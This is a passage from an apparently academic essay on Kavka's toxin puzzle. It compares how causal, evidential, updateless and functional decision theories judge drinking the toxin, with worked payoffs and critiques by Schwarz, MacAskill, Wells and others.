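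One of Meacham's own examples shows that ranking strategies as if the agent were sure to follow them can produce bad advice for an agent who won't. An alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere of the local bar but believes that if she goes she will start drinking. The best strategy is to go and stay sober, so cohesive theory recommends going, even though she expects to give in. Similarly, suppose the billionaire in the toxin puzzle charges 500 units to take part. The strategy of paying the fee, intending to drink and then drinking is worth 480, so a cohesive agent should pay. But if she has good reason to think that she will refuse to drink when the time comes, she can expect to lose about 490.

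### Why an agent would keep the policy overnight

Demski and colleagues examine when an agent has a motive to change how she chooses. They remark that updateless agents "should have no need for commitments", and they prove a result to that effect for the version of the theory that selects whole policies. This suggests that such an agent would have no motive to drop her theory the next morning, whereas a causal agent who had bound herself would want to be released.

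In their proof, Demski and colleagues assume what they call policy fairness, meaning that a policy's value depends only on the behaviour it results in. For any policy in which the agent modifies herself, for example by removing her ability to refuse, another policy produces the same outward behaviour without the modification. The two policies are then equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify herself.

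In the toxin puzzle, she would therefore pay nothing at eleven o'clock to be bound to drink, whereas a causal agent would pay 970 units. She would also pay nothing the next morning to become a causal agent, because a policy of switching theories at breakfast leads to the same behaviour as a policy of never drinking, which is worth 10 units when evaluated before the scan.

It is less clear whether Kavka's story satisfies policy fairness. Both tables satisfy it because their chance of payment depends only on what the agent would do. In the story, however, the billionaire pays for a state of mind, and two people who would behave identically in the afternoon might have had different intentions at midnight. The pill is a counterexample to fairness. It does not change the afternoon behaviour of someone who always refuses, yet it raises her expected utility from 10 to 990, and an updateless agent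 would modify herself by swallowing it. The theorem therefore applies to the toxin puzzle only to the extent that intentions match later conduct, which the condition for drinking also requires.

Demski and colleagues are not satisfied with this result, because a single calculation fixes the whole policy and the agent at midnight never has to trust the agent the next afternoon. They also prove similar results for the version that chooses one act at a time. In one of them, the agent knows that her later self will use the same rule but not which act the rule will select. This is closer to how a person relates to her own future, but the proofs need strong assumptions, including that the agent does not fall into coordination traps. An agent caught in the strict scanner's trap violates that assumption and would pay 970 units to be bound, just as a causal agent would.

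These results concern someone who is already updateless. They explain why she would not want to stop being updateless, and so why she can predict at midnight that she will drink. They give a causal agent who is already looking at her balance no reason to become updateless, since by her present standard the change would leave her 10 units worse off. Levy, in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, denies that even a rational intention makes drinking the toxin rational.

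### Which earlier beliefs count

An updateless agent needs a set of earlier beliefs from which to rank her policies, which causal and evidential agents do not. In the toxin puzzle, the time at which she held those beliefs matters greatly. On the causal version of the theory, beliefs from nine in the morning, after the scan but before she checks her account, are too late because no policy adopted then can influence the payment. She has to rank her policies using beliefs from midnight or earlier.

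Going back to before the offer often makes no difference. If she thought there was one chance in a million of ever meeting such a billionaire, this case contributes less to the expected value of each policy, but by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same. But before the offer she must also allow for other people she might have met. One might be a rival billionaire who scans people with the same accuracy and pays 1,000 units to anyone who would refuse the toxin in Kavka's story. A policy of refusing gains 980 units if she meets the rival, and a policy of drinking gains about 970 if she meets the original. If she once considered the two meetings equally likely, refusing is the slightly better policy, and she should refuse even though she has in fact met Kavka's billionaire. By the evening of the offer she knows which billionaire she has met, and if she chooses a policy using her beliefs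 from then, she should choose drinking.

Demski (2024), in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, gives a more outlandish example of this difficulty. An agent initially gives a 50% probability to ending up in a world of lizards, who richly reward anyone whose policy is to update in the ordinary way. If the reward is large enough, she will refuse to pay the counterfactual mugger on Earth, even though the lizards don't exist. People who say that updateless theory recommends paying assume that nothing else in the agent's earlier beliefs interferes, which is a large assumption because an agent who is going to learn about the world has to begin by taking many strange possibilities seriously.

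Meacham lists three candidates for the initial beliefs: the first beliefs the agent ever had, which he finds arbitrary; the beliefs she ought to have if she had no evidence; and the beliefs of an ideal subject in her situation. The tables use the beliefs of a woman who has just read the billionaire's contract, and these match none of the three. Anyone who wants the tables' answer has to explain why she may take the contract into account but not the bank balance.

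Demski and colleagues describe a variant of counterfactual mugging that suggests an explanation. The coin has an unknown bias, and the agent watches some practice tosses before the real one. The mugger asks for $10 on heads and offers $100 on tails. In one version, the reward depends on what the agent would do after the practice tosses she actually saw, so the best policy is to estimate the bias from those tosses and pay unless the chance of heads is above 10/11. In another version, the reward depends on what she would do across all the practice tosses she might have seen, and the best policy is to pay regardless of what she saw. She should therefore learn from the practice tosses if and only if the mugger's reasoning takes their actual results into account.

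Kavka's scanner examines the agent at midnight, after she has read the contract. Its result depends on what she would do under that contract, not under a different one. So she can safely use everything she knew by midnight, unless someone like the rival billionaire has made a reward depend on her ignoring it. She cannot safely use her bank balance in the same way, because the scanner's result depends on whether she would still drink after seeing it.

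The same test applies to anything else she learns overnight. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a doctor will tell her in the morning that she is allergic to the toxin, and that drinking it would cost her 2,000 units instead of 10. With the lenient scanner, a policy of drinking if paid, even if she is allergic, is worth 960.4. A policy that makes an exception for the allergy is worth 980.2 if the scanner accepts intentions with that exception, but only 9.9 if it rejects them. It seems natural for the scanner to accept them, since few ordinary intentions hold regardless of medical advice, and in that case the agent should refuse to drink on learning that she is allergic. If the scanner rejects them, updateless theory requires the allergic agent to drink, which leaves her 1,000 units worse off than if she had never heard of the billionaire.

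## Functional theory: whether the scanner depends on the agent's decision function

An updateless agent compares what would happen under each of her policies, so she needs to know which events would be different if her policy were different. Functional decision theory treats her choice as the output of a mathematical function she computes as she decides, so these events are the ones that depend on that output, including earlier events. Its advice about the toxin therefore depends on whether the scanner's reading at midnight depends on the function that produces her choice the next afternoon.

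Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) set out functional theory's forerunner, which adds computations to ordinary causal diagrams and represents the agent's decision as the output of one of them. Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) then singled out two ideas as promising: choosing policies instead of acts, and asking what would follow if a computation had a different result. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein describe functional theory as a successor to timeless theory and a generalisation of Dai's updateless theory.

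### Dependence on a function

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the central idea with two calculators on opposite sides of the world, both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither influences the other, but anyone who sees one display 7336 can be fairly sure the other will too, because both displays depend on the same sum. They call this subjunctive dependence. Causal dependence is a special case. For example, a scribe copying the result from a calculator in Paris would write something else if the result were different. If calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colours are not subjunctively dependent, because buying a green one for Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

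People can be related in this way too. Suppose an agent and her psychological twin, who reason in exactly the same way, sit in separate rooms and must each cooperate or defect. They get $1,000,000 each if both cooperate and $1,000 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A causal agent defects, because she cannot influence her twin. A functional agent reasons that she and her twin will reach the same conclusion, so she compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and cooperates. On this view, a good predictor is like an imperfect twin, because the predictor's model of the agent produces the same decision as the agent nearly every time.

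Each of the three theories can be written as a quantity to maximise. Let *V* be the utility of the outcome, *x* what the agent has observed, *a* an act, and *F*(*x*) the output of her decision function on input *x*.

Evidential: E(*V* | observed *x*, act = *a*)

Causal: E(*V* | do(act = *a*), observed *x*)

Functional: E(*V* | do(*F*(*x*) = *a*))

E stands for expected value. The "do" operation, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, sets one variable to a chosen value and changes only what depends on it. A causal agent applies it to her act, so only the act's effects change. A functional agent applies it to the output of her decision function, which changes her act and everything else that depends on that output.

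Like updateless theory, functional theory does not discard possibilities that conflict with what the agent has seen. Her observation only determines which output she sets. If she finds the million in her account, she sets *F*(paid), and if she finds nothing, she sets *F*(unpaid).

### The full boxes and the drive to the city

Yudkowsky and Soares analyze the transparent Newcomb problem with a 99% accurate predictor. Suppose the agent would take the $1,000 if she found the other box empty.

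*F*(full) = leave the $1,000: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

*F*(full) = take both: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So she leaves the $1,000, even though she can see the million. When she considers taking both boxes, she imagines a situation where the second box is probably empty and she never faces this choice. She refuses to imagine her decision changing while an accurate prediction of it stays the same. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that she doesn't believe in backward causation.

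Under functional theory, Parfit's hitchhiker should also pay the driver. If the lie detector is 99% accurate, outputting "pay" has an expected loss of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990, while outputting "refuse" has an expected loss of $990,000.

A lie detector in the desert can depend on a decision made later in the city because the agent predicts that decision in advance. *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, explains that she uses a model of her own decision procedure to predict what she will do in town. If the procedure's output is to pay, so is the model's, and she can truthfully say that she will pay. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* adds that this prediction affects her face, which the driver reads.

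### Two scanners

Yudkowsky and Soares never mention the toxin puzzle, and the theory's other defenders seem not to have analyzed it. The verdicts below are derived from what they say about these two cases and the smoking lesion.

The first case is a modelling scanner. At midnight it builds a model of how the agent makes decisions, runs the model on the situation where she finds the million in her account, and reports an intention to drink if the model drinks. It is right 99% of the time, so the values are the same as for the more lenient scanner considered under updateless theory. If she would refuse to drink when unpaid, *F*(paid) = drink is worth 980.1 and *F*(paid) = refuse is worth 10, so she drinks.

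A temperament scanner would detect a brain rhythm found mostly in stubborn people, who are more likely than others to resolve to do something unpleasant and more likely to go through with it. The agent either had this rhythm before she read the contract or did not, and nothing she decides will change that. Drinkers will have won more often than refusers, but only because stubbornness contributes to both winning and drinking.

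This case resembles the smoking lesion. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, a lesion makes people love smoking and gives them a 99% chance of fatal lung cancer, compared with 1% for everyone else. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and avoiding death from cancer is worth $1,000,000. Under functional theory, she should smoke, because a different output from her decision function would change whether she smokes but not whether she has the lesion. The lesion changes what people want, so those who have it run a slightly different function from those who don't, and she cannot tell which function is hers. If *p* is the probability that she has the lesion, smoking is better by *p* × $1,000, because the output she is considering controls what she does only if she has the lesion.

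The toxin calculation has the same form. Let *p* be the chance that the temperament scanner pays her, which doesn't depend on what her function outputs. Outputting "drink" is worth 990*p* and outputting "refuse" is worth 1,000*p*. If *p* is 0.5, the values are 495 and 500, so she refuses.

Yudkowsky and Soares think the smoking lesion is a confused example and discuss it only because of its place in the literature. If everyone in the population followed evidential theory, nobody would smoke, and smoking would not be correlated with the lesion. The temperament scanner has a similar problem. If it tested only functional agents, all of them would refuse to drink and its readings would not be correlated with drinking, so the correlation has to come from people who decide in some other way.

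### Which kind of scanner Kavka describes

Kavka's scanner detects an intention, not a forecast of what the agent will do, and the billionaire does not care whether she drinks. But an intention is also more than a trait that happens to accompany drinking. For functional theory, the important question is whether her intention at midnight depends on *F*(paid).

The scanner depends on a clear-headed agent's decision function because her intention depends on what she expects herself to do. If nobody can intend to do what they are convinced they will not do, she has to consider at midnight what she would decide on finding the money, which in effect means working out *F*(paid) in advance. She cannot form the intention if the answer is "refuse", but nothing prevents her from forming it if the answer is "drink". The modelling scanner contains a model of her later decision, whereas with Kavka's scanner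 she models the decision herself and the scanner detects the result. The driver's choice in the hitchhiker problem depends on what the hitchhiker would do in the city in the same way.

A blog post by Beeminder, a company that sells commitment contracts, argues that an intention with no consequences attached is just a prediction of one's own behaviour, so the agent cannot honestly intend to drink the toxin. This goes too far, since a person can predict that she will oversleep without intending to. But functional theory requires only the weaker claim that an agent who expects to refuse the toxin cannot intend to drink it. The post also assumes that the agent will refuse once the money is no longer at stake, but a functional agent would not predict this about herself.

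Her intention need not match her prediction every time. Suppose that, with probability *c*, she works out what she would do in the afternoon and forms the matching intention. Otherwise her temperament determines her intention, and she intends to drink half the time regardless of what her decision function outputs. Suppose also that the scanner is 99% accurate and that an intention to drink only if paid is enough to satisfy it. If *c* is 10%, she has the intention 55% of the time if her function outputs "drink" and 45% of the time if it outputs "refuse".

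*F*(paid) = drink: 0.549 × 990 = 543.5

*F*(paid) = refuse: 0.451 × 1,000 = 451

Drinking remains the better output if *c* is above about 0.5%, so functional theory recommends it to almost anyone whose thoughts about the afternoon have some influence on what she intends at midnight. The exceptions are people whose intention would be the same either way, such as a gifted self-deceiver who could convince herself at midnight that she would drink and then refuse. Arbital's reply about the hitchhiker is that most of us are not good enough at deception or self-deception to break the connection.

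### The test of binding oneself beforehand

Yudkowsky's 2010 paper offers a way to distinguish predictors from lesions. Its example is a gene that makes people fond of chewing gum and prone to fatal throat abscesses. Among carriers, 89% of those who chew gum die of abscesses, compared with 99% of those who do not. Among non-carriers, the figures are 8% and 11%. Chewing gum protects both groups, but chewers die more often overall because so many of them carry the gene.

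If a causal agent could make an irrevocable resolution before the predictor examined her, she would resolve to take one box, since this would cause the predictor to fill it. But she would have no reason to resolve in advance to avoid gum. Yudkowsky presents this as a preliminary argument that the two problems differ in structure, against the common view that they are the same.

By this test, Kavka's scanner belongs with the predictor. A causal agent would give up as many as 970 units to be bound to drink before Kavka's scan, but none before a temperament scan, because the reading would be the same either way and drinking would only make her ill.

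The test doesn't show that an unbound agent should drink. A causal theorist can accept its result and still refuse the toxin, because, as Schwarz argues about the boxes, a bound agent has no decision left to make.

The test also does not always detect subjunctive dependence. Suppose a scanner pays people who are calm at midnight, and signing a binding contract would calm the agent. She should sign, although the reading does not depend on what her function would output in the afternoon. Conversely, Meacham's predictor made the prediction before the agent was born, so no resolution could influence it, but the prediction might still rest on an accurate model of her decision function.

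### Supposing a mathematical falsehood

If the agent's function outputs "drink" when she has won, that is a mathematical fact, just as 6288 + 1048 = 7336 is. To evaluate refusing, she has to suppose that it is false. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory theory of such suppositions, and they call this the main drawback of functional theory compared with causal theory.

Schwarz, who refereed their paper for a philosophy journal, raises three worries about it in *On Functional Decision Theory*. The first is that in ordinary mathematical reasoning, anything follows from a falsehood. If the agent falsely supposes that her function refuses the toxin, it follows both that her account is empty and that it contains the million. The second is that someone who accepts basic arithmetic but denies one of its consequences no longer has coherent probabilities, which theories of expected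 utility normally require. The third is that it is unclear how much else the supposition changes. An agent who supposes that her function refuses to drink needs to know whether it would still pay the driver in the hitchhiker problem. If it would not, she might drink the toxin because of the advantages of paying for lifts in the desert.

Schwarz sees no need for the impossible supposition. The agent could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who drinks, which is an ordinary possibility, since some possible agents do. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a related proposal, in which she imagines using a different decision function. They conclude that this does not avoid the problem, because the predictor has modelled the function she actually uses. She would still have to imagine that model behaving as if the function had a different output.

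The temperament scanner can also cause a problem for Schwarz's version. Drinkers tend to be stubborn, so an agent who supposes that she is the kind of person who drinks must decide whether to suppose that she is stubborn too. If she does, she may drink in order to have a brain rhythm that her decision cannot affect. She avoids this problem if she instead supposes that her decision function has a different output, because the rhythm does not depend on that output.

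Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is impossible. An agent also needs to answer only a narrow question, such as how this scanner's reading would differ if her output did. This is a good reply for an agent who does not yet know what she will decide. But Kavka's agent has to expect that she will drink in order to intend at midnight to do so, and by the afternoon she may be almost certain of her own output. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that she still has to consider the alternative, but she is then supposing something she is nearly sure is false, unlike a mathematician reasoning about an open conjecture.

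Arbital questions whether causal theory's suppositions are any better. Imagined alternatives do not exist anywhere, so nobody can check them against the facts. A causal agent who pictures herself taking both boxes and finding the million imagines that a reliable predictor fails on just this occasion. Arbital argues that if one has to imagine that 91 is prime, it is better to imagine it prime everywhere than prime in one place and composite in another. MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), from the research institute that supported Yudkowsky and Soares's work, likewise says that the two sides disagree about precisely how to construct the alternatives. Schwarz denies that causal theory has a similar problem, because to imagine taking one box is to imagine that one's decision function outputs taking one box, which is not impossible.

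Arbital's argument shows that a causal theorist cannot simply assume that the causal way of imagining alternatives is correct, but it does not provide the missing rule for imagining them the functional way. The agent does not need a general rule with the modelling scanner, because the story specifies what the scanner computes, but she does need one when she has not been told what depends on what.

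*Operationalizing FDT*, a post on the Alignment Forum, proposes to define dependence among logical facts by which of them become independent once others are known, much as statisticians infer causes from data. This works only for facts the agent is still unsure of, so she may have to return to an earlier state of knowledge. The method still relies on intuition at one step.

The post also identifies a choice about the "do" operation, which can either keep or discard observations of things that depend on the act. The choice makes no difference in ordinary causal reasoning, because people cannot observe the effects of an act before they perform it. But a hitchhiker deciding whether to pay has already seen that she is in town, which depends on whether her algorithm pays. The operation has to discard that observation to get the verdict that she should pay. In the toxin puzzle, it would have to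 discard the agent's observation of her bank balance if the scanner models her decision, but not if it detects her temperament.

### Where prediction ends and correlation begins

The contrast between the two scanners assumes we can tell dependence from mere correlation. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, argues that there is no sharp line between them. A predictor need not run anything like the agent's algorithm. If Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, the predictor could do better than chance by asking where people come from. On the most natural reading, functional theory treats this as mere correlation and recommends taking both boxes. MacAskill thinks most ways of predicting people are like this, so the theory would recommend two-boxing in most Newcomb problems, even though the appeal of one-boxing was supposed to motivate the theory.

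The temperament scanner is a case of this kind, and the advice to refuse the toxin seems reasonable there. Someone who wants to drink whenever drinking is correlated with payment will find functional theory too restrictive, but could adopt an evidential version of updateless theory instead.

MacAskill next objects that tiny physical changes could reverse the theory's advice. Suppose a lesion-like state both inclines people to take one box and puts the money in that box. Functional theory says to take both boxes. Now suppose an agent examines this state, predicts from it what people will do, and fills the boxes accordingly. MacAskill expects the theory's supporters to recommend one-boxing here, and asks why it should matter that the same influence passes through somebody's mind. In a long series of cases where a simple physical process gradually becomes a full predictor, the advice would also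 switch abruptly at some point.

A functional theorist can answer part of this. Suppose a technician looks at the agent's brain rhythm, concludes that she will drink, and pays her. The technician would have reached the same conclusion whatever the agent's decision function output, so the agent should refuse, just as she should if a machine had paid her automatically. It makes no difference whether someone is making a prediction. As for the abrupt switch, dependence can come in degrees. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an imperfect model weakens it without eliminating it, and in the earlier example the advice changes when *c* passes about 0.5%. Drinking and refusing are worth almost the same at that point, so a small change in the scanner reverses the advice only when the choice makes little difference to her payoff. This reply assumes, though, that there is a fact about the degree of dependence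 in each case.

MacAskill doubts that there is a fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. His example is a foreign calculator that displays a minus sign wherever ours would not, and omits it wherever ours would display one. Whether it runs the same algorithm as ours depends on what its users take the sign to mean. This example may not be a strong objection, because both displays would change if the sum were different, however people read the sign. MacAskill's more serious objection is that on most accounts of computation, a physical process runs a great many algorithms at once. Part of the American economy might happen to match the agent's decision function. She would then have to imagine the economy changing along with her decision about the toxin, even though the economy is clearly irrelevant to that decision.

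Abram Demski replied in a comment on MacAskill's critique that functional theory is an umbrella term for a family of theories and that its vagueness was partly deliberate. He thought the indeterminacy problems also affect other theories, at least when they apply to agents who are computer programs and can prove things about their own behaviour. For a clearer statement of the main ideas, he pointed to updateless theory, which has a definite standard of success: the best policy is the one with the highest expected utility by the agent's own prior beliefs.

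### Functional and updateless theory compared

The updateless standard is clear once the problem specifies how likely payment is under each policy, but in the toxin puzzle the choice of scanner leaves this open. Suppose the agent does not know whether she has the rhythm that the temperament scanner detects, and that, as in the hidden-account example, drinkers have an 89.2% chance of payment and refusers a 10.8% chance. An updateless agent who uses these conditional probabilities will drink, while a functional agent will refuse.

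| What the scanner responds to | Functional theory | Updateless theory, using conditional probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| A model of her afternoon decision | Drink (980.1 against 10) | Drink (980.1 against 10) |
| An intention that follows her own prediction 10% of the time | Drink (543.5 against 451) | Drink, given the same chances of payment |
| A stubborn temperament | Refuse (500 against 495) | Drink (883 against 108) |

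An updateless agent could avoid drinking in the temperament-scanner case by considering only what her policy would cause or what depends on it. But she would need an account of dependence too, as a functional agent does, so moving from functional to updateless theory only postpones MacAskill's question.

The two theories also overlap in what they choose. The functional formula given earlier selects one act for one observation. Yudkowsky and Soares say in their notes that they prefer a version that selects a whole policy, as Arbital's formula does, but used the simpler one because it is easier to explain. As far as they can tell, the choice between them matters only in problems with several agents.

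Kavka's puzzle suggests that comparing whole policies can matter for a single agent too, unless the scanner counts as another agent. Because his billionaire requires an unconditional intention, an agent who uses the simpler formula can make the same mistake as one who follows Dai's original rule, and refuse the toxin. An agent who compares whole policies drinks it, whatever she had expected herself to do.

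## Whether a better policy makes drinking rational

Suppose the billionaire makes his offer to 1,000 people who always drink and 1,000 who always refuse, and all of them intend at midnight to do what they will later do. If the scanner is right 99% of the time, he pays 990 of the drinkers and 10 of the refusers. The drinkers do better on average, but among people who were paid, the refusers do better because they also avoid the illness.

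| People compared | Drinkers' average | Refusers' average |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who had the offer | 980 | 10 |
| Only those he paid | 990 | 1,000 |
| Only those he did not pay | −10 | 0 |

The drinkers are 970 units better off overall, but the refusers are better off by 10 both among the people he paid and among the people he didn't. Nobody in the debate disputes these figures. Causal theorists think the agent should look at the row that describes her situation, and evidential theorists agree once she has seen her balance. Updateless and functional theorists think she should look at the top row, even though every paid agent who drinks gives up a comfortable day and gets nothing in return.

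### The argument from policy to act

The argument for following the top row has three premises.

1. Before the scan, a policy of drinking has a higher expected utility than a policy of refusing.
2. It is rational to have the policy with the highest expected utility.
3. If it is rational to have a policy, it is rational to act on it when the time comes.

It follows that the agent should drink the toxin even after she has seen the million in her account.

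Causal theorists can accept the first premise for Kavka's scanner, because the intention to drink causes the payment. The premise fails for a scanner that detects only a stubborn temperament.

The second premise assumes that she can have the better policy. But an agent who expects to refuse the toxin cannot form the intention to drink it, so whether a clear-headed agent can have that policy depends on the third premise. If the third premise is true, she can expect to drink, and if it is false, she expects to refuse. Both positions are consistent, so the difficulty of forming the intention doesn't favour either side.

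Most of the dispute is about the third premise. Gauthier, whose plan-based case for drinking anticipated the newer theories, later weakened this premise. Greene (2018) reports in *Success-First Decision Theories* that Gauthier came to think people should carry out a plan only if doing so leaves them better off than if they had never made it.

### Good dispositions and disastrous acts

Derek Parfit objected to Gauthier that a disposition can be worth having even when acting on it is foolish. Chappell adapts one of Parfit's cases in *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*. Tom is visibly disposed to carry out his threats, whatever the cost to himself. He straps on a bomb and tells his neighbour Joe that he will blow them both up unless Joe shines his shoes. Joe shines them, and later takes a pill that visibly disposes him to ignore threats. Tom then leaves him alone, until one day a mental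 glitch makes him threaten Joe again. Joe ignores the threat and the bomb goes off. It was foolish of Joe to ignore that threat, even though taking the pill was sensible.

Joe's disposition harms him only because Tom made a mistake, whereas the disposition of Kavka's paid agent makes her ill every time it works as intended. But she ends the day 990 units ahead, while Joe dies. A policy theorist who wanted to condemn Joe's act and approve of hers could use Gauthier's later restriction, since she is better off than if she had never planned to drink. Updateless theory cannot separate the cases this way, because it implies that Joe should ignore the threat, provided that such glitches were rare enough when he chose his policy.

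Chappell also discusses Yudkowsky's principle that a rational person never ends up envying somebody else's mere choices. In Yudkowsky's example, Rachel takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem and envies Irene, who took one. Chappell replies that Rachel envies Irene's disposition, not her choice, because Rachel would most like to have the disposition and then surprise the predictor by taking both boxes. The toxin puzzle supports this reply, because a refuser who envies the drinkers wants the intention they had at midnight. With that intention, she would still prefer to skip the toxin, which would bring her average to 990 instead of their 980.

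One of Chappell's commenters replies that updateless theory and its relatives are designed for a world that responds to what people would do, regardless of why they would do it. This answers another of Chappell's examples, in which a demon tortures everyone whose rational capacities exceed some minimum, but not Joe's case, because Tom responds to what Joe would do.

A more direct defence denies that there are two questions. In *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #3*, Heighn answers the objection that decision theories are not about what kind of agent one wants to be with "Yes they are". If choosing an act is the same as choosing what kind of agent to be, the third premise needs no further support. That equivalence is plausible in the evening, when the agent's conclusion about drinking helps determine what she intends. It is harder to accept the next afternoon, because drinking can no longer help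 her win, even if it would show that she is the kind of person who does.

### Which successes to count

Supporters of functional decision theory often say that its followers do better. Schwarz replies that this depends on how one measures success. If we compare people who face the same choice in the same circumstances, causal agents do better. Of two people who both find the million in their accounts, the one who refuses the toxin ends up with 1,000 units and the one who drinks it ends up with 990. Functional agents do better only if we also count how often each kind of agent gets the million.

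Schwarz agrees that it can make sense to count this, and compares it to asking what decision rule an engineer should build into an agent. But the answer then depends on the agent's environment. If someone punished functional agents by giving them only bad options, the engineer would be wise not to build one. In Schwarz's case of Procreation, a functional agent does worse without anyone punishing him. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he suspects that his father faced the same choice and followed functional theory. If following the theory meant not having children, he might not exist, so under the theory he should have them. He ends up with a worse life than a causal agent.

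An engineer could also produce agents that drink without changing their decision theory. Schwarz suggests giving causal agents different values, such as a pride that makes them resist blackmail. Suppose an agent hated breaking resolutions so much that doing so would lose her 11 units. Once the billionaire had paid her, she would end up with 990 if she drank and 989 if she refused, so drinking would be rational under causal decision theory, and she could foresee this at midnight. Kavka excludes such people by stipulating that his agent takes no special pride in keeping promises to herself. Such pride would still give a community most of the benefits of follow-through.

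In a 2019 comment, Schwarz proposes to test theories by their results across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about. Only the lower two rows of the table count in this test, so refusing wins. The test leaves out the fact that drinkers are 99 times as likely to be paid, which supporters of drinking consider the most important fact in the story. Schwarz concedes that no one can prove that this test is the better one.

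Demski prefers to rank policies by their expected utility under the agent's prior beliefs, a test that uses only the top row. In an exchange with Demski, MacAskill did not find this test compelling for choosing between decision theories. Each test gives the answer its supporters already accept, so neither is enough alone to persuade the other side.

### Wealth and unequal opportunity

One-boxers have long asked two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells treats this taunt as an inference to the best explanation. One-boxers are richer on average, and the proposed explanation is that they choose rationally and two-boxers do not.

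Wells offers a different explanation, using a case called Bluecomb. An observer puts a million dollars in an opaque box if the chooser appears to have blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, always takes only that box, and Green, who has green eyes, always takes both boxes. Blue becomes far richer, but only because of the observer's preference. Blue needlessly gives up the $1,000 in the other box every time, and Green could not have done better. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor might rely on a brain scan for some property that one-boxers tend to have, and that property would then have the same role as blue eyes.

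Wealth is a good guide to rationality only when people have equal opportunities. Suppose a fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice, and people can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. On average, those who take it for free gain $1,000 and those who pay lose $2,000, and only their choices explain the difference.

By Wells's standard, the drinkers' wealth does not show that drinking the toxin is rational. In the afternoon, most of the drinkers are choosing between 1,000 and 990, and most of the refusers between 0 and −10. The drinkers end up richer because they had better options, even though each chose the worse of the two.

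However, the comparison with eye colour is weaker here than in Newcomb's problem. Kavka's agents all sign the same contract in the evening and face the same scanner at midnight. They later have different options because they reached different conclusions about drinking, whereas eye colour does not depend on deliberation. A policy theorist can therefore say that the agents had equal opportunities in the evening, when it mattered. The causal theorist will answer that they did not, because an agent who correctly expected to refuse could not form the intention to drink. This answer assumes that refusing is rational, which is the point in dispute.

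Wells also turns the argument from wealth against evidential theory by adding a predictor and a light to the coin-toss case. After the coin toss determines what is in the box, the predictor forecasts whether the agent will pay for the box. If the box holds the cheque and the predictor expects her to take it for free, the predictor turns the light on. If the box holds the invoice and the predictor expects her to pay, the predictor turns the light off. In the other two cases, a second coin toss determines whether the light is on. The agent can look at the light at no cost, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

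If she looks, evidential theory recommends buying the box whether the light is on or off. When it is on, for example, deciding to buy is evidence that the predictor forecast the purchase, and in that case the light could be on only if the box held the cheque. Before looking, she hopes that she will not buy, so she pays the $2,000. She loses $1,000 a round on average, while a causal agent gains $1,000. The first coin toss does not depend on anything about either agent, so Wells concludes that evidential theory gives bad advice.

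Evidential theorists might blame their losses in Wells's case on being unable to bind themselves. Wells answers that causal agents can't bind themselves either and still do better, so the inability can't explain the difference. The same reasoning causes trouble for causal theorists in the toxin puzzle, where Kavka's contract stops everyone from arranging to be bound and people who are willing to drink still do better. A causal theorist who accepts Wells's reasoning has to explain why refusers end up poorer by unequal opportunity alone.

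### Whether the billionaire rewards irrationality

Another explanation for why refusers end up poorer is that the billionaire pays people for being irrational. Greene rejects the corresponding claim about Newcomb's problem. The predictor rewards people it predicts will take one box, whatever theory leads them to do so. A causal theorist may believe that taking one box is irrational, but the reward doesn't depend on whether the act is rational.

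Greene excludes any test in which the reward depends essentially on which decision theory the agent uses. If a demon killed everyone who followed causal decision theory, that would not show that the theory is bad, just as poisoning the patients who receive a flu treatment would not show that the treatment is ineffective. The toxin puzzle is a fair test by this standard, because the billionaire pays anyone who intends to drink, whatever their decision theory. He would pay an updateless agent with that intention, someone who believed in backward causation, and even Mele's Ted, who expects an evil genius to make him drink anyway and whose intention need not be irrational.

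Yudkowsky and Soares use a stricter standard, under which the outcome may depend only on what the agent does, or would do, in the problem itself. Kavka's offer meets this standard, like policy fairness, only to the extent that intentions match later behaviour. A predictor can be defended on the grounds that he rewards only a predictable act, but this defence does not fully extend to a reward for a mental state. It works for agents whose intentions follow from accurate predictions of what they will do.

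Schwarz objects that the stricter standard was made to suit functional decision theory. A causal theorist could equally call Newcomb's problem unfair, because the outcome depends partly on what is already in the box, which the agent cannot control. In the toxin puzzle, the bank balance is also outside the agent's control by the afternoon.

To test whether the offer is biased, suppose the billionaire instead paid people for intending at midnight to refuse the toxin. Causal agents would win the prize, and so would updateless and functional agents, because refusing would now be the best policy. Updateless and functional agents therefore do well under both offers, while causal agents do well only under the reversed one. This is some evidence against the charge that Kavka's billionaire rewards irrationality. It doesn't show that drinking is rational, since causal theorists already agree that the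 intention to drink is worth having.

### Testing theories instead of acts

Greene gives the most developed case for judging a theory by its results. On this view, a decision theorist is like a drug researcher, except that the experiments are imaginary and their results follow from the description of the problem. In one of Greene's examples, taken from the economist Thomas Schelling, two people in separate rooms each say "heads" or "tails" and win a prize if they match. Standard game theory lets them pick at random, which wins half the time, but most people say "heads" and do much better. Schelling considers a rule that succeeds in this way rational, whatever its justification.

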